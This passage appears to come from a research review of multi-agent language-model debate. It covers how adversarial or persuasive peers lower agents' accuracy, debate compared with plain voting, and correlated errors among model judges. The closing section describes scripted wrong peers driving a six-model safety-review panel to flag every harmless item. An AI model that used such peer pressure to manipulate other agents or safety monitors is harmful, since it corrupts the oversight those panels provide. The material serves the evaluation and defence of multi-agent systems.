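Ko and colleagues conclude that a single long-winded peer can be as disruptive as a larger group of adversaries. This holds for the 7B model on the settled gender stories, where the extra length lowered the score by 3.2 points and a second adversary lowered it by 3.5. But the claim is too strong in general, because for the 14B model on the same stories, the extra length lowered the score by 9.5 points and a second adversary lowered it by 16.2. A longer message can also contain more arguments, so it is unclear whether the representative responded to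 length or to content.

An experimenter can remove the influence of unequal numbers by giving each side one speaker. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), a judge model hears one advocate for a true answer and one for a false answer, with arguments of 30 to 300 words. The paper also proposes a measure that gives more weight to mistakes the judge makes with higher confidence.

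**Style.** Three adversaries that appealed to their own credibility, to logic or to emotion had no more effect on Qwen2.5 7B than three that argued neutrally, and sometimes had less. The 14B model was more sensitive to style. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered its accuracy across all subject groups of MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered it on the open BBQ stories, by up to 7 points. Style made no difference on the settled stories, where length had mattered most. Two models are too few to show that larger models generally respond more to rhetoric.

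### What in a message persuades

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tests the effect of an argument separately from the effect of the answer it supports, by keeping one peer and one wrong answer fixed and varying the text around the answer. Hao and colleagues used 500 cases from 100 questions, selected because GPT-4o agents had tended to give up correct answers on them. The prompt presented the correct answer as the agent's own earlier answer, which was true in 253 of the 500 cases.

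| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that did nothing to solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the agent chose the peer's answer. The figures do not show that GPT-4o is three times as easy to persuade as the other models, because Hao and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which GPT-4o was weak. In a separate test on 14,055 cases, with three peers wrong and one right, Qwen3-Plus abandoned its correct answer only 2.1 percentage points less often than GPT-4o.

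Comparisons within each column are safer. Saying that the answer was correct added nothing for GPT-4o and little for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 14.4 points for Qwen3-Plus. Results for asserted certainty were also mixed in tests with several peers. Reasoning about the question was more effective than general text in all three models, by 8.8, 25.4 and 18.0 points.

The effect of the general text varied. In the main experiment, it added 13.4 points to the effect of the bare assertion on GPT-4o. When Hao and colleagues made fresh calls on a smaller set of 145 cases, it added only 2.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance, while the specific reasoning still added 22.1 points beyond the general text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the correct answer more often after reading the general text (85.8 per cent of cases) than after reading the wrong answer alone (77.6 per cent). An argument with no content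 may have made the wrong answer look less credible.

Length also complicates these comparisons. The general text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific reasoning was about 100 tokens longer than the general text. The general text's extra length did not make DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3-Plus any more likely to adopt the answer, so the content of the specific reasoning probably mattered, not just its length, at least for these two models.

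For GPT-4o, though, most of the effect came from seeing the peer's answer. A second version of the experiment, on 500 cases, included a control with no peer, in which the agent chose the designated wrong answer 8.2 per cent of the time. This rose to 63.6 per cent when a peer stated that answer and to 77.8 per cent when the peer argued for it. On these selected questions, seeing the answer added about 55 percentage points, and the argument added another 14.

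Being persuaded by specific reasoning is not a defect in itself, but agents may respond to wrong reasoning as readily as to correct reasoning. The experiment did not test this, because every message supported a wrong answer. Giving equally long arguments for correct answers to agents that start with wrong ones would show whether the models can distinguish correct reasoning from wrong reasoning.

### Questions without a right answer

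An agent that changes its view on a matter of opinion has not made an error, but researchers can still ask what changed its view and whether the outcome reflects the arguments or the make-up of the group. For *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Choi, Kim and colleagues ran more than 2,500 debates on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and the gender pay gap. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three turns, a GPT-4o agent instructed to remain neutral picked the more persuasive side.

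Each debate paired a larger and a smaller model from the same developer, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers used size as a proxy for ability. They ran each match-up twice, with the models swapping sides, because GPT-4o had biases, most clearly against the death penalty. The table averages the two versions.

| Match-up | Turns won by the first side |
|---|---|
| Two larger models against one larger | 62.1% |
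| Two smaller models against one smaller | 64.9% |
| One larger model against one smaller | 67.3% |
| One larger model against two smaller | 62.1% |
| Two larger models against one smaller | 78.8% |

Adding a second debater helped a side slightly less than using a better debater did. When the larger model faced two smaller opponents instead of one, its share of the turns fell by only about 5 points on average. Outnumbered two to one, it won about 66 per cent of turns when it argued for the proposal and 58 per cent when it argued against. Choi and colleagues also tried majorities of four to one and eight to one, and the neutral agent sided with the majority more often as the majority grew. This effect was clearer with GPT-3.5 debaters than with GPT-4o mini debaters.

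The paper's term for these choices, conformity, does not fit them well. The neutral agent had to name the more persuasive side, so even an agent with no tendency to conform would choose the larger model if that model argued better. The advantage of a second debater is more ambiguous. Two agents can raise points that one leaves out, or the neutral agent may favor the side with more speakers regardless of what they say. Debates in which the additional agents only repeat earlier arguments would distinguish these explanations.

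Developers also can't use a single test of accuracy to determine when such influence is harmful. On MMLU-Pro, a capable adversary does damage because the answer it defends is wrong. In a debate on basic income, a group of agents may reach a different conclusion because one side could afford a better model. That would be a problem for anyone using the group to advise on policy or simulate public opinion, even if no agent had made a mistake.

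### Whether persuasive agents are also hard to persuade

Ko and colleagues used both sizes of Qwen2.5 as adversary and as representative, so their experiments allow a rough check of whether the agents that argue best are also the hardest to persuade. If they are, a capable adversary would both sway others and resist correction, and a capable honest agent could protect its group. The table shows how many points of accuracy the representative lost on MMLU-Pro when it faced three adversaries instead of none.

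| Representative | Against three 7B adversaries | Against three 14B adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.1 | 15.3 |

The 14B model was clearly more persuasive than the 7B model but hardly more resistant. It lost a somewhat smaller share of its original accuracy (33 per cent, against 42 for the 7B model, when the adversaries were 14B models). But it also had better support, because the two peers that tried to answer correctly were 14B models too. On BBQ, it resisted the weaker adversaries slightly better than the 7B model did, and the stronger ones slightly worse.

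Reasoning models seem to have both qualities. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) finds that they hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly under persuasion, and that they become much more persuasive when other agents can read their reasoning. Their resistance to persuasion has limits, as the collapse of o4-mini against a majority of adversaries showed. The gain in persuasiveness depends on what a developer chooses to pass between agents, so the same model could have much more influence in one system than in another.

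*A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* gives a small example from live debate. GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20-Fast discuss photographs of crops, and the researchers count how often an agent cites a peer's reasoning when it changes its diagnosis. Grok-4.20-Fast revised its diagnosis in only 1.3 per cent of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited it 324 times. Grok-4.20-Fast was also among the least accurate of the three, so greater accuracy does not explain its influence.

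GPT-4.1 was even more persuasive. Its peers cited it 899 times, with Qwen-VL accounting for 882 of those citations. But GPT-4.1 also yielded more often than Grok-4.20-Fast, citing its peers 267 times, compared with 27 for Grok, so the most influential agent was not the one that yielded least. These are raw counts rather than rates, and most of them reflect how readily Qwen-VL changed its answers. To separate an agent's persuasiveness from its peers' readiness to change their answers, researchers would need to test every persuader against every target on the same questions and with the same starting answers.

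A language model may be persuasive without understanding arguments well. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can sustain a debate and change the minds of human participants and audiences, but fail to show that they understand an argument's quality or whether its premises are supported. If this also holds between agents, a model could persuade its peers and still be unable to recognise a bad argument.

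## What happens to correct answers over rounds of debate

Debate can turn correct answers into wrong ones even when every agent is trying to answer correctly. Wynn and colleagues tested all ten possible groups of three agents drawn from three models of very different ability (GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). The questions came from MMLU, CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. The agents answered alone and then debated for two rounds. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate for seven of the groups, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

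| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
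| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Across all ten groups and three benchmarks, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 cases, including every group on CommonSenseQA. Wynn and colleagues stress that it fell even in groups where the stronger models had the majority. When that majority was two copies of GPT-4o mini, the losses were at most 2.2 points, which is within the noise between runs. The clear example of this is the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 7 to 8 points on every benchmark. But a group of three Llamas lost about half as much, so the weaker Mistral can't account for the whole loss.

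Debate helped most when GPT-4o mini was in the minority and the group's initial vote was much less accurate than that model alone (82.6 per cent on MMLU and 93.2 on GSM8K). Some of the other agents evidently adopted its correct answers. Still, no mixed group ended up clearly more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone, so a developer who knew which model was strongest could have used it alone and skipped the debate.

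In both rounds, agents switched from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse, and those that had kept a correct answer in round 1 were less resistant to changing it in round 2. An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. The risk also depended on the model and the task. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4o mini and Mistral made far fewer switches from correct to incorrect answers than Llama.

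Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent these switches by telling each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total. They did this because political scientists had found that paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias. Harmful switches did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

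Informational influence could explain this failure. An agent that takes its peers' answers as evidence is already using them to look for the correct answer, so a reward for accuracy gives it no reason to discount them. The reward was also only a sentence in a prompt, whereas the people who conformed less in Franzen and Mader's experiment received real money.

### A model in which expected belief stays constant

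In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why debate might not improve answers on average. In their model, each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer. It gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's weight divided by the sum of all its weights. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

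Suppose five identical agents each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer, which is the probability that it gives that answer, is 3/5, or 0.6. All five agents answer, then each reads all five answers and adds 1 to the matching weight for each one. If only two answers are correct, both weights become 5 and belief falls to 0.5. The table lists every possible outcome.

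| Correct answers among five | Probability | New weights (right, wrong) | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3, 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4, 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5, 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6, 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7, 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 8, 2 | 0.8 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6. To see why this holds in general, let A be an agent's total weight, p its belief in the right answer and n the number of answers it reads. Its weight on the right answer is Ap. If the agents it reads are right with an average probability of p, it can expect np of the n answers to be correct. Its expected new belief is therefore (Ap + np) / (A + n), which equals p. A process like this, whose expected next value is always its current value, is a martingale.

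A particular group's belief can fall even though the expected belief is constant. If the five agents happen to give only two correct answers and their belief drops to 0.5, nothing in the model pulls it back towards 0.6, and the expected belief from then on is 0.5.

The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition because they start with the same weights and add the same tally, but mixed groups do not. Suppose an agent with weights of 4 and 1 debates two agents with weights of 2 and 3. Together they give 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6 correct answers on average. The stronger agent's expected belief therefore falls from 0.8 to 5.6/8, or 0.7, and each weaker agent's rises from 0.4 to 0.45, while the group's average stays the same. Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups may have worked partly like this,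 with weaker agents improving while a stronger one got worse.

A more serious limitation is that the model counts agents' answers but leaves out their arguments. Each answer adds 1 to its weight, whether the argument for it is sound or poor. If each correct answer added 2 instead, three correct and two wrong answers would change the weights from 3 and 2 to 9 and 4, and belief in the correct answer would rise to 0.69. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that arguments make no difference. It also assumes that agents change their answers only in response to their peers.

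In this model, a round of debate can make a majority vote slightly less accurate even though the average belief does not change. Five independent agents that are each right with a probability of 0.6 produce a correct majority 68.3 per cent of the time. Repeating that calculation for each row of the table and averaging the results gives 66.7 per cent after one round of debate. The vote gets worse because all five agents now become more or less accurate together. With two possible answers, debate improves the vote when belief in the right answer starts below one half.

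### The model against its own data

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by running five rounds of debate among five copies of one model and plotting the agents' average accuracy, which they describe as essentially flat. The table gives the figures for Qwen2.5-7B on five of their seven benchmarks, along with its accuracy answering alone in separate runs.

| | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
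|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 40.5 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.4 |

Accuracy in medicine was flat. In formal logic, it fell in every round after the first, from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random movements on 126 questions should mostly cancel out. Even if the agents' accuracy on a typical question moved up or down by 30 points, the average would move by only about 3 points.

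The largest departures from the model's predictions came earlier. The plotted series seems to begin after the first round of debate, since the language model was far more accurate alone on arithmetic and GSM8K than at the start of the series. If so, the plot leaves out a 27-point fall in arithmetic accuracy. Persuasion may not be the main cause of that fall, because Choi and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens and asked agents to state their answer at the end. After reading several long replies, some agents may have reached the cap before answering.

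A more direct test supports the model better. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of debate five times from the same starting point and compared the agents' average accuracy before and after. Across three rounds and two language models, the change was between −0.5 and +2.3 points. However, the test covered only formal logic, and only debates in which each agent read responses from a few of the others.

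The model is more useful as a baseline than as a description of how agents behave. If accuracy rises or falls steadily over many questions, something must be favouring one kind of answer. Possible causes include better arguments, agents responding differently to right and wrong peers, and the request to reconsider.

### Debate and plain voting

Choi and colleagues then compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over all seven benchmarks.

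| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate beat a single agent, but voting without debate did better still. Further rounds made the result worse. After five rounds, the Qwen agents as a group were slightly less accurate than one agent working alone.

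Much of the advantage of voting comes from the two maths benchmarks. On arithmetic, voting on the Qwen agents' first answers was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for two rounds of debate. On the other five benchmarks, Qwen averaged 70.3 per cent with two rounds of debate and 69.1 with voting, while Llama averaged 64.7 with debate and 66.1 with voting. So outside maths, short debates were about as accurate as voting but took more computation.

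The comparison between voting and debate also depends on how the researchers' program extracts the answers. With the extraction method that Du and colleagues used, the Qwen agents scored 67.0 per cent on GSM8K by voting and 75.3 after debate. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0 and debate 88.7. The older method had marked many correct answers wrong because it failed to find them in the text. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to debate may therefore have come from replies that were easier for the program to read.

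Voting and debate gave closer results with stronger models. Five Qwen2.5-32B agents scored 94.3 per cent on GSM8K by voting and 94.0 per cent after two rounds of debate. Three GPT-4 agents did slightly better after debate on CommonsenseQA and slightly worse on arithmetic. In professional medicine, Qwen2.5-7B agents with different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scored 84.2 per cent after debate and 82.4 per cent by voting.

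If debate gains nothing on average because right and wrong answers have equal influence, favouring the right ones should help. Choi and colleagues tested three ways of doing this over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Rule added to the debate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| An agent keeps its answer if it matched the last round's majority | 75.2% |
| An agent adopts the last round's majority answer with 30 per cent probability | 75.8% |
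| An agent keeps its answer once it is correct | 82.9% |
| No debate, vote on the first answers | 76.9% |

Only the last of the debate rules beat plain voting, and no developer could use it because it requires knowing the correct answers. Its result also overstates what preventing harmful switches could achieve. With two options and six attempts, an agent that guessed at random each time would be right at least once 98 per cent of the time, and the rule would then keep that correct guess.

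The two practical rules made agents conform more to the majority, which helps when the first majority is usually right, and this recovered most of what debate had lost. More conformity also brings the debate closer to the initial vote, so it is unsurprising that neither rule improved on that vote.

### What peers add to a second attempt

Both Wynn and colleagues and Choi and colleagues compared debate with the agents' first answers, so neither study could separate the effect of peers from the effect of being asked again. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, includes controls that separate the two. Ten copies of one model answered alone and then revised twice, either after reading their peers' responses or without seeing them. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with larger, unusual ones, and from five difficult MMLU subjects.

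| Questions and model | Vote after debate | Vote after revising alone | Average agent after debate | Average agent after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 56.1% | 54.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 14.4% | 37.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 36.9% | 32.2% |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 59.9% | 62.2% |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 59.0% | 63.5% |
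| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.8% | 42.4% |

The vote was less accurate after debate in all six rows, and debate used two to three and a half times as many tokens. The average agent, however, was more accurate after debate in three rows. On GSM-Hard, voting raised the Qwen agents' accuracy by 7.0 points after they revised alone, but by only 2.7 points after they debated. After debate, 83.5 per cent of the agents gave their group's most common answer, compared with 73.0 per cent after revising alone. Fewer independent errors remained for the vote to correct, as in the five-agent example.

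Qwen did no better when its agents read reasoning about the problem they were solving, either. The vote was correct 58.8 per cent of the time after debate, and 63.2 per cent when the agents instead read reasoning about unrelated GSM-Hard problems. Some of that unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic, so it may not have been pure noise.

Most of the individual gaps are less certain than the paper's significance tests imply. Each model answered only 100 questions per benchmark, except Qwen on GSM-Hard, which answered 1,017. The tests also appear to count three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate cases. Qwen's 6-point gap on MMLU comes largely from one poor run, and when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7, debate was slightly ahead on that benchmark, at 61.7 per cent against 60.0.

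Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is too large to be noise, but conformity doesn't explain it well, because the agents agreed less after debate than after revising alone. Only 42.3 per cent gave the group's most common answer after debate, compared with 55.2 per cent after revising alone. Agents that had been right gave up their answer 70.0 per cent of the time after reading their peers' responses. In a third of all cases, the group was right after revising alone and wrong after debate. In more than half of those cases, a majority of the agents had been right at the start, so a simple vote at that point would have returned the correct answer.

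The length limit caused a similar collapse on MMLU. With replies capped at 350 tokens, 82.2 per cent of Ministral's replies after debate ended without a readable answer, and the group finished 26.3 points below agents that had revised alone. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to 3.3 points. This makes it more plausible that length also hurt Choi and colleagues' agents, but the limit doesn't explain Ministral's results on GSM-Hard, where almost every reply was readable.

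Bertalanič and Fortuna also point to questions that the vote got wrong even though at least one agent had the right answer, and attribute these mainly to peer pressure. But for Qwen on MMLU, such cases made up 13.7 per cent of questions after debate and 21.0 per cent after agents revised their answers alone. When ten agents disagree about four options, at least one will often be right by luck, so these cases don't show that peers suppressed a correct answer.

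### Judges that have the answer in front of them

Agents can give up a correct answer even when they can check it. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether a student's solution to a question was correct, given the reference answer. In a debate, three judges give their verdicts, criticise each other's reasoning and revise for up to five rounds. They stop as soon as they all agree, and if they never do, the majority verdict is used.

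When three copies of Qwen3-4B initially disagreed, a correct judge changed its answer to match incorrect peers in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. Laddha and colleagues do not report how often wrong judges were corrected, but overall accuracy was only slightly lower after debate, at 87.0 per cent compared with 87.8 per cent for a single judge. In all five debates among copies of one model, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.6 points lower than for a single judge.

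The high rate and the small loss are compatible. There are only two possible verdicts, so three judges who disagree must split two to one. If only one judge is correct, persuading that judge doesn't change the group's verdict, which is already wrong. Debate turns a correct majority into a wrong one only when the wrong judge persuades at least one of the two correct judges. Some of the loss may also come from a difference in temperature rather than from debate, because none of the three copies ran at the single judge's temperature.

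Combining different models did not help in Laddha and colleagues' experiments. Their best debate among three different models at the same length limit scored 84.5 per cent, 3.3 points below its strongest member's score alone. They suggest that a confident wrong verdict can spread because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other judges little reasoning to examine.

### Who sees whom

If errors spread when agents read their peers' responses, letting each agent read fewer peers might reduce that spread. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many peers each of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents could read.

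| Peers each agent reads | 2 | 4 | 9 | None, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote, GSM-Hard | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy of the vote, hard MMLU | 60.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Agents giving the most common answer, hard MMLU | 81.6% | 85.4% | 90.1% | 81.0% |
| Tokens per question, hard MMLU | 7,854 | 10,316 | 17,401 | 6,170 |

Agents that read two peers instead of nine used less than half the tokens and were about as accurate. Agreement rose steadily with the number of peers.

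The paper reports that conformity was already high with two peers, at 77.2 per cent on MMLU. This figure seems to count every agent whose answer matches its peers' most common one, including agents that already held it. Among agents that read unrelated problems, the same measure was 25.4 per cent, about the rate expected by chance with four options. Since 87 per cent of the agents gave their group's most common answer before reading any other agent's answer, a high rate of matching is weak evidence that they conformed.

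Choi and colleagues likewise found little difference between agents that read everyone and agents that read only a few neighbours. After two rounds, the Qwen groups averaged 73.8 and 73.3 per cent, and the Llama groups 69.3 and 69.9. The centralised layout, where a single agent writes each update, did much worse, at 65.5 per cent for Qwen and 60.9 for Llama. The gap was largest in maths, where Qwen scored 73.0 per cent on GSM8K in the centralised layout and 88.7 when every agent read every reply. In the centralised layout, a mistake by the central agent reaches the whole group, and no independent answers remain to outvote it.

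### The case for debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the agents in these debates could do better under different instructions. They had pairs of different models look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses. Because different models tend to miss different mistakes, a judge that always sided with the correct model would have made 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better model of the pair. Debate could in principle achieve some of that improvement.

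Their experiments compare three sets of instructions. In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned answer before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, which follows Du and colleagues, the models revise towards agreement. In the collaborative version that Chen and colleagues propose, each model supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own claims and states its confidence. A program checks that quotations match the source exactly, and a judge decides at the end. The two models do not debate if they agree from the start, so they cannot talk each other out of a shared correct answer.

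Chen and colleagues scored the results with F2, which combines precision (the share of reported mistakes that are real) with recall (the share of real mistakes that a system reports) and gives recall more weight. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Pair, with the judge's model first | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
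| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

When two models had similar ability, ordinary consensus-seeking debate did better than the stronger model alone. When one model was much weaker, debate did no better than the stronger model in one pair and worse in the other. Chen and colleagues observed that the result was often close to the average of the two models, and that how the models settled disagreements depended little on which one was right. The weight model predicts roughly this, because it gives right and wrong answers equal influence and pulls a strong agent towards the group's average.

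Chen and colleagues attribute both failures to incentives. A competitive debater benefits from convincing the judge whether or not its answer is correct, so in the worst case its messages give the judge no information. Models that seek agreement may drop a disagreement that would have led the judge to the right answer. The proofs treat debaters as players with fixed goals, whereas the models in the experiments were only told to pursue those goals. The proofs also assume an ideal judge, which could ignore uninformative messages and do no worse than before. The real judges did much worse, and the transcripts contain invented evidence and overconfident claims.

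The collaborative version did better than consensus-seeking debate in all four pairs, but its advantage depends partly on which score is used. When it paired GPT-4o mini with Llama-3.1-70B on maths problems, the published scores imply a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of about 64 per cent, so more than a third of its alarms were false. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, collaborative and consensus-seeking debate scored almost the same for the two evenly matched pairs (76.3 against 76.1, and 76.1 against 76.3). Collaborative debate had a clearer advantage on F1 when one partner was weak.

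Extra computation doesn't explain the gains. With a similar number of tokens, collaborative debate beat repeated sampling from either GPT-4o mini or Llama-3.1-70B. Votes that combined repeated answers from both models levelled off at an F2 of about 82, even with 28 calls per question, which is about 1 to 1.5 points below debate. Finding and quoting evidence is especially useful on this task. On GSM8K, where two smaller models had less to learn from each other, repeated sampling from the better one reached 90.8 per cent and collaborative debate reached 90.6.

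## How a majority vote turns shared pressure into a group error

Much of the benefit of the debates described above came from the vote. The case for voting dates back to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a majority of fairly reliable voters is more reliable than any one of them. His argument holds only under conditions that language-model agents often fail to meet, and a message that every agent reads before voting can make the vote amplify errors instead of guarding against them.

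### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose n voters, where n is odd, choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Summing this over k from (n + 1)/2 to n gives the probability of a correct majority. If p is 0.6, three voters reach a correct majority 64.8 per cent of the time, nine voters 73.3 per cent, and 101 voters about 98 per cent.

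Larger groups are more likely to reach a correct majority when each voter's chance of being right, p, is above one half. Adding two voters changes the result only if the margin was a single vote and both vote against the current majority. They correct a wrong majority p/(1 − p) times as often as they overturn a right one, which is 1.5 times as often when p is 0.6. When p is below one half, this ratio is below one, so each addition makes the group less accurate. Nine voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time reach a correct majority only 26.7 per cent of the time.

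A vote can therefore fail because the voters' errors coincide, or because something pushes p below one half for all of them at once, and the two failures are closely related. For example, nine agents might each be right 80 per cent of the time, except on the one question in ten that comes with a misleading text, where each is right 20 per cent of the time. On average, each agent is then right on 74 per cent of all questions. Nine independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 94 per cent of the time, but these nine do so 88 per cent of the time. Their errors coincide across the full set of questions because the misleading text makes all nine likely to be wrong on the same ones. Within those questions their errors are independent, but each agent is wrong 80 per cent of the time.

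In this example, adding agents could not raise accuracy above 90 per cent, because a large group is almost always wrong when the text misleads it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove the general result that as a jury sharing one body of evidence grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. A secret ballot does not remove this limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), shared evidence, concepts and methods correlate votes even when no voter influences another, though people often assume that such votes are independent.

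### Nine judges and about two votes

Language models often make the same errors even when they haven't seen each other's answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model, working alone, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of effective votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation. The nine models therefore had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

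The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Kohli also simulated a panel of nine independent judges that made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, and it was right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one for independent judges. When the real judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

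The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those on which annotators disagreed most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies. Using models from different developers doesn't seem to be enough to prevent shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that combining model families did not by itself make the judges' errors independent when they shared a prompt.

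### One message to six reviewers

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested the effect of a misleading message on a panel of six open-weight models that review content for safety: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The items, 200 from each of six datasets, include user prompts, model replies, dialogue and descriptions of everyday actions.

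Each model first judges alone whether an item is safe or unsafe, then judges it again after reading one line from each of six scripted peers. In the main condition, all six peers give the wrong label, in lines such as "Ava: My current choice is A." In the control, which Hu and Qu call silent peers, each line is a notice that a reviewer abstains. The panel flags an item if at least four of the six models call it unsafe, so a tie counts as safe.

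One of the harmless items is a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when alone, and all six called it unsafe after the peers did. Three of them then rated its harmfulness at 8 out of 10, while Llama still rated it at 0 despite calling it unsafe.

The table shows how often the models and the panel flagged harmless items. The last column gives the expected panel rate if each model kept its own error rate but the models erred independently.

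| | Average model | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Wrong peers | 87.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In the first two rows, the vote made the panel more accurate than its average member. With wrong peers, the vote made the panel less accurate than its average member, and the panel flagged all 1,483 harmless cases.

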